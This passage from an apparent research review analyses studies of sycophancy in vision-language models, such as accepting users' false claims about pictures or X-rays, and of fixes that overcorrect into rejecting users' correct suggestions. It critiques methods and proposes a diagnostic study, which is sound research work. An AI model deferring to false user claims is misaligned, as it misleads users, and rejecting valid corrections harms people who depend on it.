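Adding this direction d in the late layers at increasing strengths α produced no contradictions, even at the greatest strength. "Supports" fell from 89.8% to 83.1% of answers, and "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%.

Eldagla and colleagues also removed the "inconclusive" option. InternVL2-8B then reported a contradiction for 3.0% of normal X-rays paired with abnormal reports, 1.3% of correctly matched pairs, and none of the pairs in the other two mismatched groups, which combined abnormal X-rays with normal reports. They conclude that the model is uncertain about the mismatch and is not hiding an answer.

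This conclusion depends on whether d represents a mismatch. Probes trained to tell matched from mismatched pairs reached an AUC of 0.638 to 0.654 in the four models. The AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen mismatched pair higher than a randomly chosen matched one, so guessing gives 0.5. A medical image-text model without a language model reached 0.595.

The composition of the data could explain the probes' scores without any detection of mismatches. There were 738 mismatched pairs, of which 481 had normal reports and 257 had abnormal ones. There were also 738 matched pairs. If these were the same X-rays with their own reports, as the numbers suggest, 257 had normal reports and 481 had abnormal ones. A probe could then ignore the X-ray and call every pair with a normal report mismatched. It would classify 481 of 738 pairs correctly in each set, so

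AUC = ½ (481/738 + 481/738) = 0.65

All four probes scored within 0.015 of this value, so the direction d might mostly reflect the difference between normal and abnormal reports. If so, we would not expect steering along it to produce objections. Eldagla and colleagues leave a text-only control to future work.

The researchers also did not check whether the models could read the X-rays. A model that cannot tell a normal X-ray from an abnormal one cannot detect, and so cannot conceal, a contradiction between the image and the report. It would probably accept most reports however the researchers steered it. Asking each model about the X-rays without any report would show whether it can read them. Without that test, the study gives only weak evidence against the misreport account.

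### Replacing a user's opinion

The most direct test of how a user's opinion affects a model's internal states used text-only language models. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. Before each question, the user named a wrong option and said they believed it was right. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, although this figure includes questions they would have got wrong anyway.

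The user's claimed expertise changed the rate by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. Whose opinion it was mattered more. Models agreed more often with "I believe" than with the same belief attributed to a third person, which suggests that they do not treat a user's claim exactly like any other text.

In a logit lens analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right option nor the user's option had a clear lead in the early layers. With a neutral question, the right option pulled ahead from about layer 16. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the user's wrong option pulled ahead and was dominant by about layer 19, while the right one never gained a strong lead.

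Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of what the model has learned. But if the model had settled on the right answer and then suppressed it, the right option should have ranked first for a few layers before another option overtook it. The result better fits the no-settled-answer account, or a text version of the changed-processing account, since the opinion came before the question and could affect how the model processed it. However, the logit lens may have missed a correct answer encoded at another position or in a different form.

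They then swapped states between neutral and opinion runs. Inserting neutral states into the opinion runs reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. But they made the swap at layer 32, the model's last layer, so it mostly replaced one finished answer with another. A swap between layers 10 and 20 would have given better evidence of where the opinion took effect.

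Results from Llama may not hold for other models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared agreement on factual questions with agreement on matters of opinion. The internal representations of the two were more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-3-12B.

### The closest experiments with pictures

In *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Thube (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether statements about pictures were true. The model accepted 78% of the plainly false ones, such as a claim that a couch was above a teddy bear. Thube then took internal states from runs in which the model had rejected a false statement and inserted them into runs in which it had accepted a different false statement about the same picture. This corrected about 23% of the errors.

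Thube corrected the model's errors while keeping the picture fixed, which neither Nooralahzadeh and colleagues nor Zhang attempted. But every donor run ended in "false", which was also the right answer for every receiving run. A state that carried only that word would have corrected the error whatever the picture showed. Inserting the same states into runs with true statements would test whether they make the model reject every statement. Thube also reports the largest effects in cross-attention layers, which LLaVA-1.5 does not have, so the reported location is hard to trust.

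*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* gives stronger evidence, from counting tasks, but it switches off parts of the model instead of swapping states between runs. Its leading requests overstated the number of objects by one to five, and the researchers used only pictures that the model had counted correctly when asked a neutral question. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average, which removes whatever information the head carries about the particular prompt. They ranked the heads by how often this restored the true count, then switched off the top three in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other models.

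| Model | Repeats the false number | Same, random heads off | Same, selected heads off | Gives the true number | Same, selected heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 43% | 38% | 1% | 46% | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 57% | 55% | 3% | 38% | 71% |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 64% | 58% | 10% | 31% | 71% |

With the heads switched off, the models could still repeat a sentence on request when it matched the picture, so the intervention had not disabled copying in general. The researchers had chosen these heads based on counting, but the heads also mattered for colour. When a prompt gave an object the wrong colour, switching them off reduced acceptance of that colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

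The most influential attention head in each model was in the first layer. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use the same language model with different vision encoders, and they shared their top two heads and five of their top ten. The tendency to adopt the number in the prompt therefore seems to come largely from the language model, not the vision encoder.

This is hard to reconcile with a misreport account in which the user's number enters only when the model chooses its answer. In the first layer, the text positions have barely begun to gather information from the picture, so a head there cannot be suppressing a finished count. It more likely passes the number in the prompt to other text positions, where it can affect all later processing.

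Switching off a head in the first layer restored the true count, which shows that the evidence from the picture was still available. But switching off that head also changes the input to every later layer, so the result does not show that the model had worked out the count in the original run. The model may have counted correctly only once the false number no longer affected it.

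## Where fixes have been tried and what they did

If a user's false claim takes effect at one point in a model, a change at that point should prevent the error. Researchers have tried changing the layers that combine image and text, the user's message, the way the model picks its words, and its training. Some of these changes greatly reduced sycophancy, but they provide limited evidence of where the error begins, because a change at one point can make up for a fault at another. Several also made models reject correct claims from users.

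### The encoder

In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 open models were harder to mislead with a user's false claims when their vision encoders resembled the human visual system. V1 to V3 in the title are the first areas of the brain's visual cortex, which respond to edges and simple patterns at particular places in view. The researchers did not alter any encoder, so the study reports a correlation, not the effect of a fix.

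The test of resemblance used photographs that eight people had viewed in a brain scanner. A regression predicted each person's brain activity from the encoder's output, and the encoder's score was how well the predictions matched the scans for new photographs. Each model then received 6,400 false claims, such as that a clearly visible dog was not there. The model had to agree or disagree, and if it disagreed, a second message applied more pressure.

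Models whose encoders better predicted activity in the early visual areas tended to accept fewer false claims (r = −0.44). This is weak evidence, because only 12 models were tested and randomly shuffling their acceptance rates gave a correlation at least as negative about 7% of the time. The link was strongest for claims that denied a visible object (r = −0.60). Of the 30 combinations of brain region and claim type, only this one reached the usual threshold for significance, and chance alone would produce one or two such results.

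Much besides the score for early visual areas also affects whether a model accepts false claims. Qwen2-VL-2B had the highest score but accepted 73.1% of the false claims, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a lower score and accepted 8.5%. Shah and colleagues conclude that a good encoder is not enough if the language model is too compliant. Another weakness of their test is that every claim was false. SmolVLM-500M looked the most resistant because it accepted none of the claims in the first message, but a model that answered "disagree" to everything would get the same result.

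Even a reliable correlation would not show that claims affect the encoding, because these encoders receive no text. A better encoder might give the model stronger evidence to weigh against the claim. Shah and colleagues propose training encoders to resemble the early visual areas more closely, then repeating the test to show whether the resemblance causes the resistance.

### The fusion layers and the layers above them

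Li and colleagues, who built the MM-SY benchmark, tried increasing attention to the picture when a user disputed a correct answer. They changed the attention scores before the model turned them into weights. If e is the score of a visual token, the new score is

e′ = e + λ|e|

With λ = 0.9, the value used for LLaVA-1.5, a score of 2 becomes 3.8 and a score of −2 becomes −0.2. In both cases, the token's weight relative to the words grows about sixfold.

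Applying this change to the upper half of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers reduced sycophancy from 94.6% to 64.4% and raised accuracy on the original questions from 84.7% to 88.3%. Applying it to the lower half reduced accuracy to 26.8%, about what guessing among four options would give. The gains were smaller in two other models. In InstructBLIP, sycophancy fell from 68.8% to 59.6%, but accuracy also fell by 8.3 points. In BLIP-2, sycophancy fell from 38.3% to 34.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

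Li and colleagues conclude that too little attention to the picture in the upper layers leads to sycophancy. But giving more weight to the picture also gives less to the user's words, whether they are right or wrong. LLaVA-1.5's acceptance of correct answers from the user also fell, from 98.6% to 67.0%. The upper half of the network includes both layers that gather visual information and layers close to the output, so the experiment cannot show whether user framing changes how the model processes the picture or only what it reports.

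To reduce errors caused by question format, Fan and colleagues added eight learned vectors to the end of each yes/no or multiple-choice prompt, without changing the model's weights. They trained the vectors to make the model answer correctly and to make its attention to the image match its attention when the same question is open-ended.

On V*, the benchmark with small targets, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 3.0 points in all five models tested. V* has around 300 questions, so each model gained fewer than ten correct answers. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 2.7 points on HallusionBench, which tests visual illusions and errors driven by language, and GLM-4.1V lost 1.3 points on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects a picture contains.

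Matching the attention seems to matter. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over four benchmarks rose from 62.5% to 64.0% with the full method, but only to 62.6% when the researchers trained the vectors on correct answers alone. The gain is fragile, though, since using 12 vectors instead of eight gave 62.9%. The vectors come after both the picture and the question, so in a causal model they cannot change the hidden states at the picture and question positions. Those states must still have held the information needed for the extra correct answers.

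Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried steering on prior conflict, using pictures such as the blue banana. They took the difference between a model's average hidden states for altered and ordinary pictures and added it at every position. Adding it only at the last position had no effect. In a second method, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many separate features. They then strengthened 50 features associated with the altered pictures and weakened 50 associated with the usual colours. The table gives accuracy on 293 altered pictures and shows how many answers each method corrected and how many it made wrong.

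| Model | Before | Adding a direction | Changing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0% | 87.4% (6 corrected, 2 spoiled) | 88.1% (6 corrected, 0 spoiled) |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6% | 87.0% (16 corrected, 6 spoiled) | 87.4% (14 corrected, 3 spoiled) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4% | 91.8% (11 corrected, 1 spoiled) | 90.4% (8 corrected, 2 spoiled) |

The better method for each model reduced errors by only 15% to 29%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the best of five layers for each model.

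In InternVL2-8B, steering at layer 3 raised accuracy by up to 3.8 points, while steering at about layer 26, where the altered colour overtakes the usual one, raised it by no more than 0.3. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues infer that the crossover is where the decision becomes visible, not where to change it. The larger gain from early steering fits awkwardly with their view that the models fail late, at arbitration. Early steering may work by making the colour signal stronger than normal, which would help whether or not the original signal was adequate.

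### The user's message and the choice of words

The simplest fix is an instruction. When Li and colleagues told models to be confident and stand up for what is right, sycophancy fell from 94.6% to 86.8% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 90.6% to 77.7% in InternVL-1.5, and accuracy barely changed.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, instead removed the claim from the question. They tested false claims such as "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't." The language model first rewrites the question in neutral form. The full model then processes the picture twice, once with each version, and a method called contrastive decoding combines the scores that the two runs give each possible next word:

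combined score = (1 + α) · neutral score − α · score with the claim

The weight α increases when the two runs disagree more. For the football photograph, let D be the score of "three" minus the score of "two". The formula then becomes

D(combined) = D(neutral) + α [D(neutral) − D(claim)]

If D is 2 with the neutral question and −1 with the false claim, and α is 0.5, the combined value is 3.5. The method therefore favours "three" more strongly than the model does with the neutral question alone. A further step, meant to adjust for emotional wording, has no effect because its formula multiplies every word's probability by the same number and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

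The table shows accuracy on the hardest version of POPE and on RealworldQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes.

| Model | POPE, neutral | POPE, false claim | POPE, with fix | RealworldQA, neutral | RealworldQA, false claim | RealworldQA, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 82.2% | 49.0% | 85.6% | 52.1% | 10.7% | 51.8% |
| CogVLM2 | 86.8% | 57.0% | 87.6% | 63.7% | 9.2% | 47.7% |
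| InternVL-1.5 | 78.8% | 59.0% | 78.6% | 59.1% | 40.8% | 50.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.6% | 70.9% | 84.8% | 56.9% | 42.2% | 54.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 80.0% | 51.5% | 79.9% | 55.7% | 32.2% | 42.8% |

On POPE, the fix restored nearly all the lost accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues report that it did not harm answers to neutral questions. The recovery is very weak evidence of where the error arises, because rewriting removes the claim and leaves the model with a neutral question. That would help whether the claim affected attention, the count or the final choice of word.

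In three of the models, accuracy on POPE was slightly higher with the fix than with the neutral question. This may be because every user claim in the test was false and every question had two possible answers, so pushing the model away from the user's answer always pushed it towards the right one. When the user is right, the same formula would push the model towards the wrong answer. Suppose the model miscounts the players as two, so that D(neutral) is −0.5, and the user correctly says there are three, which raises D to 1. With α at 0.5, the combined value is −1.25, which favours the wrong count more strongly than the neutral question did.

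Some of the errors the fix removed were probably not sycophancy. In CogVLM2, the false claim overturned 36% of the right answers on POPE but only 3% of the wrong ones. A model that agreed with the user would show this pattern, because a false claim supports the wrong answer to a yes/no question. In InternVL-1.5, the claim overturned 37% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. It seems to have made that model's answers less stable without pulling them towards the user's view.

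Guo and colleagues took a similar approach with medical models, but left the pressure in the input. Their prompt, VIPER, tells the model to ignore criticism, appeals to authority and emotional language, and to answer from the medical evidence in the picture. It reduced sycophancy by 15.38 percentage points on average, and by 46.56 points in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Even with VIPER, the models kept only about 42% of their correct answers under pressure. VIPER helped more than asking for step-by-step reasoning, which sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the models repeated the user's argument as they reasoned.

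Guo and colleagues say that VIPER preserves diagnostic reasoning, but they applied pressure only to answers that were already correct, so they did not test what happens when a senior doctor corrects a real mistake. A filter that treats the doctor's authority as irrelevant may also discard a sound medical reason given in the same sentence.

Repeating the question before and after the image helped with neutral questions, but it could backfire when the question contains a false claim. The first copy would put a claim such as "there are two players" before the image, where it could affect a causal model's visual tokens. Abhinandan and colleagues did not test for this. Wording the first copy neutrally should avoid the problem.

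### Training

In the MM-SY experiments, training had a much larger effect than prompting or attention. Li and colleagues used two methods. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce good replies from 1,000 dialogues, in which it either rejected a wrong suggestion or accepted a correct one. In preference training, it learned from 10,000 dialogues to favour one answer over another. For a user who disputes a correct answer, preference training reduces the quantity

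L = −log σ(β [log P(right)/P₀(right) − log P(wrong)/P₀(wrong)])

Here P is the probability that the model gives an answer during training, P₀ is that probability before training, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. The quantity falls as the right answer gains probability relative to the wrong one.

Supervised training reduced LLaVA-1.5's sycophancy from 94.6% to 25.4%, and preference training reduced it to 5.4%. InternVL-1.5's sycophancy fell from 90.6% to 18.2% with supervised training and 13.2% with preference training. Supervised training also raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the original questions by 3.4 points. In the other cases, accuracy changed by about a point or less. The training dialogues and the benchmark used different questions from the same collection, so it is unclear how well the models would resist sycophancy on other kinds of questions.

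Hong and Quan got a very different result when they used preference training to stop Qwen2.5-VL-7B from inventing answers about blank pictures, with no user pressure involved. The preferred reply in each of 3,087 training pairs was the model's answer to the original picture, and the rejected reply was its answer to a black one. After training, the model made up answers for 99.7% of black pictures, up from 45.8%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one point.

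Hong and Quan think the model learned to reproduce the preferred text without making better use of the picture. Their choice of training pairs suggests a simpler explanation. They selected the pairs with a rule that they later withdrew because it counted refusals as visual sycophancy. On the test questions, that rule had classed 72.4% of this model's replies as visual sycophancy, compared with 25.5% after correction. If the training pairs had a similar mix, nearly two thirds of the rejected replies were refusals or statements that the picture was blank, and the training would have taught the model to stop giving such replies.

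A second attempt favored successful step-by-step reasoning over invented answers. Accuracy on complex questions rose by 24 points, but accuracy on questions about whether an object was present fell from 85.4% to 46.3% because the model became too cautious. Overall accuracy dropped by 10.7 points.

Training on outputs can reduce sycophancy, as MM-SY's preference training did, but this failure shows that it can also make a model's reports less faithful. After the first attempt, the black picture raised the likelihood of statements about blankness by an even larger factor than before, yet the model almost never made them.

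### Overcorrection

A model overcorrects when a fix for sycophancy also makes it reject users' correct suggestions. Li and colleagues measured this by having the user suggest the correct answer to questions the model had first got wrong. If we count accepting a correct suggestion as a hit and accepting a false one as a false alarm, we can estimate sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) for each fix.

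| Model and fix | Accepts false suggestion | Accepts correct suggestion | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no fix | 94.6% | 98.6% | 0.59 | −1.90 |
| Instruction | 86.8% | 88.2% | 0.07 | −1.15 |
| More attention to the picture | 64.4% | 67.0% | 0.07 | −0.40 |
| Supervised training | 25.4% | 42.1% | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Preference training | 5.4% | 1.7% | −0.51 | 1.86 |
| InternVL-1.5, no fix | 90.6% | 98.6% | 0.88 | −1.76 |
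| Instruction | 77.7% | 94.7% | 0.85 | −1.19 |
| Supervised training | 18.2% | 19.2% | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Preference training | 13.2% | 29.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Every fix raised the response criterion (c), making the models less ready to accept any suggestion, but none raised sensitivity (d′), their ability to tell correct suggestions from false ones. After preference training, LLaVA-1.5 accepted correct suggestions less often than false ones.

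These values are rough because correct suggestions were tested on questions the model first got wrong, which were probably harder than the questions used for wrong suggestions. InternVL-1.5 made few mistakes at first, so its pre-training rate for correct suggestions comes from only about 100 questions. Both methods gave equal weight to rejecting wrong suggestions and accepting correct ones, so the results are not due to training data that left out users who were right.

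Li and colleagues also had the user say that an answer was wrong without giving the right one, so the model could not correct itself by repeating what the user said. LLaVA-1.5 corrected only 3.0% of its mistakes in this test, which suggests that its 98.6% acceptance rate came mostly from deferring to the user. Supervised training raised the correction rate to 24.6%, so the trained model gained some ability to correct itself.

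When the user did not name the right answer, InternVL-1.5 corrected 33.0% of its mistakes before preference training and 35.2% afterwards. With four options, a model that always switched at random to one of the other three would correct about 33%. Li and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that the training preserved the model's helpfulness. After the training, InternVL-1.5 also corrected fewer of its mistakes when the user named the right answer (29.7%) than when the user did not.

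An experiment with text-only models suggests that overcorrection is avoidable. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how far six models' agreement shifted when the wording favoured one side or the other. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. When the models were asked to consider what they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite, the shift fell close to zero, and they still responded to genuine evidence. For the football photograph, a similar prompt would ask the model what it would answer if the user had said there were four players. It is still unknown whether this works as well when the evidence is in a picture.

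Disagreeing with the user is also a poor goal when the model has no reliable answer of its own. If a model is uncertain about an X-ray, as Eldagla and colleagues concluded theirs was, it would do better to report that uncertainty than to insist on a guess.

### Why a successful fix does not locate the error

Suppose the picture adds 2 to the model's score for "three" relative to "two", and the user's claim subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the model answers "two". A developer could make the picture's contribution 60% larger, which would raise the total to 0.2. Halving the effect of the claim or adding 1.5 to the score for "three" at the output would raise it to 0.5. All three changes produce the right answer, but they act on different parts of the process.

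Now suppose that, as the changed-processing account describes, the claim makes the model miss the third player, so the picture's own contribution falls from 2 to −1. Adding 1.5 at the output still corrects the answer even though the error arose earlier, so a successful correction at the output doesn't show that the error began there.

Training LLaVA-1.5 on which answers to prefer reduced its sycophancy and also increased its attention to the picture in its upper layers, by more than supervised training did. The improvement may therefore have come from choosing answers better or from using the picture better. Li and colleagues tested the second explanation by raising the attention directly. This reduced sycophancy much less than the training had, so the extra attention probably accounts for only part of the effect.

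Other fixes supply what the model failed to produce. *Talked Out of the Truth* showed that restoring a model's correct written reasoning repaired many answers, though that reasoning may have contained the answer. Boosting attention to a region marked by a human likewise tells the model where to look. Both fixes can work even if the original error had nothing to do with reasoning or attention.

Failed fixes are also hard to interpret. Steering InternVL2-8B at the layer where the altered colour overtakes the usual one did almost nothing, but the steering direction may have been wrong for that layer. The preference training may have failed because of mislabelled examples. Neither result rules out an error at the point where the researchers intervened.

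## A study that would locate the error

No published study appears to combine the tests needed to distinguish the three accounts of the football error. Eldagla and colleagues come closest, having used probes, steering and forced choice on X-rays paired with wrong reports. They also swapped visual tokens between matched and mismatched pairs, which changed their measure of mismatch by no more than 0.015. But they did not vary the order of picture and text, calculate d′ and c, or ask the model to match one picture to another, and their false text was a report rather than a user's claim.

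Other studies have tried some of the missing parts. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combined image-first and text-first prompts with changes to hidden states, using pictures paired with unrelated captions. PENDULUM includes true and false hints, but Rahman and colleagues recorded only the answers. In text-only models, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) swapped hidden states between plain questions and the same questions with a misleading opinion added. A study of the football error could combine these parts and add the controls psychologists use with people.

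### Photographs and wordings

The study would use 400 photographs, half with two players and half with three. If the numbers were unequal, a change in bias could look like a change in skill. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steered a model that judged damaged buildings, points out that a model more inclined to call buildings unsafe scores better on a test set of mostly unsafe buildings. Some of the two-player photographs could be copies of three-player ones with a player digitally removed. Researchers would then have to remove something irrelevant, such as a bag, from the other photographs. Otherwise, a probe might detect the editing instead of the number of players.

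Each photograph would appear with four wordings. For a photograph of three players, they might be:

| Wording | Message |
|---|---|
| Neutral | How many players are there? |
| True claim | I see three players. How many players are there? |
| False claim | I see two players. How many players are there? |
| Irrelevant claim | I own two bicycles. How many players are there? |

The three claims should have the same number of tokens, so that none gets more of the model's attention because it is longer. Half of the irrelevant claims should contain the same number as the false claim ("I own two bicycles"), and half should contain no number ("I own old bicycles"). If "two bicycles" produces as many wrong answers as "two players", the model is copying a number from the prompt rather than agreeing with the user. Researchers could also run each message without a picture, as *How Do Vision-Language Models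 Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) did with captions, to measure how strongly the words alone bias the model towards an answer.

The message would come before the picture, after it, or both before and after it. Each photograph would also have a version blurred enough to lower the model's accuracy with neutral wording to about 80%. With much more blur, many of the correct answers would be lucky guesses. Four wordings, three orders and two levels of clarity make 24 runs per photograph, or 9,600 per model.

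A flip is a change from a right answer under neutral wording to a wrong one under another wording. Flip rates should therefore include only photographs for which the model gives the right count under neutral wording, preferably in several neutral phrasings. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked about colours in eight different ways, only 81.7% of items gave the same result every time. Some flips will happen whatever the added words mean, and the flip rate under the irrelevant claim shows how many.

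Sensitivity and criterion need all 400 photographs, because leaving out the model's mistakes would make it look more sensitive than it is. If "three" counts as a yes, the hit rate is how often the model says "three" to three players, and the false-alarm rate is how often it says "three" to two. Researchers would calculate both rates separately for each sentence. "I see two players" is true of half the photographs and false of the other half, so one sentence yields both rates. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make d′ infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a benchmark that includes recognising individual animals, avoids this by replacing x yes answers out of n with

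(x + 0.5) / (n + 1)

Researchers should also check their labels against the replies before analysing the data, to avoid the kind of labelling error that Hong and Quan had to correct.

### Four measurements inside the model

The study would first measure how much the visual tokens change between wordings. When the picture comes first, the causal mask prevents the wording from affecting them, so any difference beyond rounding error means there is a mistake in the code. As a second check, when the message appears both before and after the picture, the visual tokens must match those from the text-first run.

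When the text comes before the image, any text will change the visual tokens, regardless of its subject. The study should therefore test whether a false claim makes two-player and three-player photographs harder to distinguish in the visual tokens than an irrelevant claim does. All photographs should be the same size, because Abhinandan and colleagues found that the loss from putting the question first grew from 5 to 8 percentage points as the image went from 64 to 324 tokens.

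Llama 3.2 11B, whose visual vectors stay the same even when the claim comes first, would make a good comparison with a causal model such as Qwen3-VL-8B. If putting the claim before the image did equal harm in both models, altered visual tokens would be an unlikely explanation for the harm.

Next, researchers would train probes on neutral runs to distinguish two players from three, and test them on runs with claims. They need a probe for every layer, because Veikherman and colleagues found no single layer at which visual evidence becomes readable. Comparing both kinds of photograph under the same sentence helps to separate the influence of the picture from that of the user's "two". If u is the direction that the probe uses, scaled to length one, the state h has a count score

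s = u · h

The invented figures below show three possible effects of the sentence "I see two players".

| Case | Average score, three players | Average score, two players | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| After the claim, count intact | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| After the claim, count weakened | 0.3 | −2.0 | 2.3 |
| After the claim, all scores lower | 0.5 | −3.5 | 4.0 |

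A smaller difference means this probe separates the photographs less well. If all scores fall equally, the probe may have picked up the word "two", or the claim may have made every photograph seem to contain fewer players. Removing the direction that predicts the claimed number and measuring again would test the first possibility.

A probe can also fail because the claim moved the information to another direction without destroying it, so researchers should train a second probe on the runs with claims. They also need control pictures on which the probe should succeed. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) included such controls when it probed the encoders of six models on pictures that seemed to have little effect on a model's answers. The probes scored 0.86 to 0.91 on the control pictures, so their lower scores on the others did not come from a general weakness.

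The third measurement tracks the two answers across layers at the text positions, using the logit lens. If the misreport account is right, "three" should lead in the middle layers until "two" overtakes it. If the changed-processing account is right, "three" should never gain a clear lead after a false claim. The analysis should include every written form of each answer, such as "three", "Three" and "3", as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did with colours. It should also use only layers where the right answer can be read with the lens for both two-player and three-player photographs under neutral wording. Otherwise, a general bias towards "three" could look like a correct count.

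The fourth is activation patching at text positions, with the same photograph in both runs. The neutral run can supply states for the question and the last position. It contains no claim, so the states for the claim's words can come from a run with an irrelevant claim of equal length. As a check on the code, replacing a state with itself must not change the output.

Replacing a whole state could correct the answer just by removing the user's "two", so researchers would use the method of *Seeing or Knowing?* to replace only the count score with its value from the neutral run. If the claim left the count intact, the score is the same in both runs and the swap changes nothing. If the claim weakened the count and the model uses this direction, the swap should restore "three". Researchers would first have to show that the model does use it. In neutral runs, giving a three-player photograph the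 score of a two-player one should change the answer to "two". If it doesn't, a swap that fails to restore "three" would be very weak evidence that the claim left the count intact.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, an earlier text-only study, shows why a second kind of swap is useful. It compared swaps that changed the opinion with swaps that changed the answer labels. Before a critical layer, attention heads' effects in the two tests were only weakly correlated (r = 0.26), and some heads mattered only when the opinion changed. After that layer, the effects were strongly correlated (r = 0.85). This comparison distinguished heads that carried the opinion from heads that retrieved the answer. With pictures, the second swap would change the number of players and keep the words the same.

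### An El Greco test for models

The El Greco test checks whether an error persists when the supposed distortion would also affect the comparison pictures. Firestone and Scholl found that some researchers had run such a test by accident. In one experiment, people who had seen mostly red letters judged a violet "E" to be redder than it was, and showed this by adjusting the colour of a second "E". If the first "E" had looked redder to them, the second would have too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out, so the error cannot have come from how the letters looked.

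A version for models needs a claim that would shift every count by the same amount. "I see two players" is unsuitable because it might make two-player and three-player photographs both look like two, giving the model no basis for choosing between them. A better claim is "Each of these photographs shows one player fewer than it seems to."

The model would first give the number of players in a three-player photograph after reading this claim. Suppose it answers "two". It would then read the same claim about a set of photographs and choose the one with as many players as the target, from comparison pictures with two, three and four. If the claim makes every photograph look one player short, a comparison picture with m players matches the target when

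m − 1 = 3 − 1, so m = 3

The model should therefore choose correctly. If it chooses the two-player picture, the claim cannot have produced a uniform perceptual distortion.

All the photographs should come before the claim, or all after it. If the claim came between the target and the comparison pictures, it could change only the later visual tokens in a causal model, and the distortion would no longer be uniform. Researchers should also shuffle the comparison pictures and use a model that accepts several images. They can't assume that the model can do the task under neutral wording, but it must be able to. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* reports one below-chance result, in which "yes" was more common for two different animals than for the same animal twice.

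The test could cover length as well as number. Watanabe's released code for drawing illusions lets users set the size and line width of each figure, so it could produce comparison lines that differ in length by small steps. The user would then claim that every line is 10% shorter than it looks, and the model's choices among the comparison lines would show the size of any error.

If the error persists, it could still come from a distortion that affects only the target, for instance if the claim drew attention away from one of its players. If the error disappears, the result is even less informative, since a model that subtracted one from every count in its final judgement would also choose correctly. *The El Greco fallacy and pupillometry* (Xie and Zhang, 2017) answered the original argument with evidence from pupil size, which does not depend on verbal reports. In a model, the count scores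 can provide similar evidence, because they show whether the claim changed the target and the comparison pictures equally.

### From results to fixes

The measurements together point to different places and different fixes.

| Pattern of results | Likely place of the error | Fix to try |
|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens do not separate two players from three, even under neutral wording | Encoder or connector | Better encoder, higher resolution |
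| A false claim before the picture weakens the count in the visual tokens, and an irrelevant one does not | Visual tokens, altered by earlier words | Put the picture first |
| Visual tokens intact, count weakened at text positions, and restoring it repairs the answer | Fusion layers | Change how text positions take in the picture, or have the model count before it reads the claim |
| Count intact at text positions, "three" leads until the late layers | Output decision | Train the model not to favour agreement |
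| Neither answer has a clear lead, and claims matter more when the picture is blurred | No settled answer (unresolved uncertainty) | Get a clearer picture, and have the model state its uncertainty |
| An irrelevant "two" causes as many flips as a false claim | Copying of numbers from the prompt | Weaken the attention heads that copy |

Suppose that under neutral wording the model answers "three" for 180 of the 200 football photographs with three players and 20 of the 200 with two. With the correction for extreme rates, d′ is 2.54 and c is 0. When the user says "I see two players", the counts fall to 140 and 6, which gives a d′ of 2.37 and a c of 0.66. The model still distinguishes the photographs nearly as well, but it is now biased against answering "three".

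These answers alone do not locate the error. Suppose also that the count score stays at 2.0 for three-player photographs, that "three" leads in the logit lens until layer 25 of 30, and that swapping the count score changes answers in neutral runs but not in framed runs. This pattern would place the error in the output decision. Developers should then train the model to choose its answer differently, since a better encoder would help little.

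In a different model, "I see two players" might reduce the number of "three" answers to 120 for three-player photographs and leave it at 20 for two-player ones, which would lower d′ to 1.52. If the count score at the text positions also falls from 2.0 to 0.3, and restoring it brings back "three", the error lies in the fusion layers. If the visual tokens still separate the two kinds of photograph, the encoder did not cause the error. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) offers a possible fix, which reduces the influence of text in an attention head only when text and picture push the answer in opposite directions. This would not affect a true claim that the picture already supports, but it might block a user's valid correction.

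Unresolved uncertainty needs its own row because most of the other fixes depend on the model already containing a right answer. Eldagla and colleagues expect harder prompting to fail when a model has no definite answer. They recommend methods that keep the model's attention on the image or turn an internal signal of doubt into an explicit statement. A model could also be certain about some photographs and uncertain about others, so researchers should classify the results for each photograph as well as the average.

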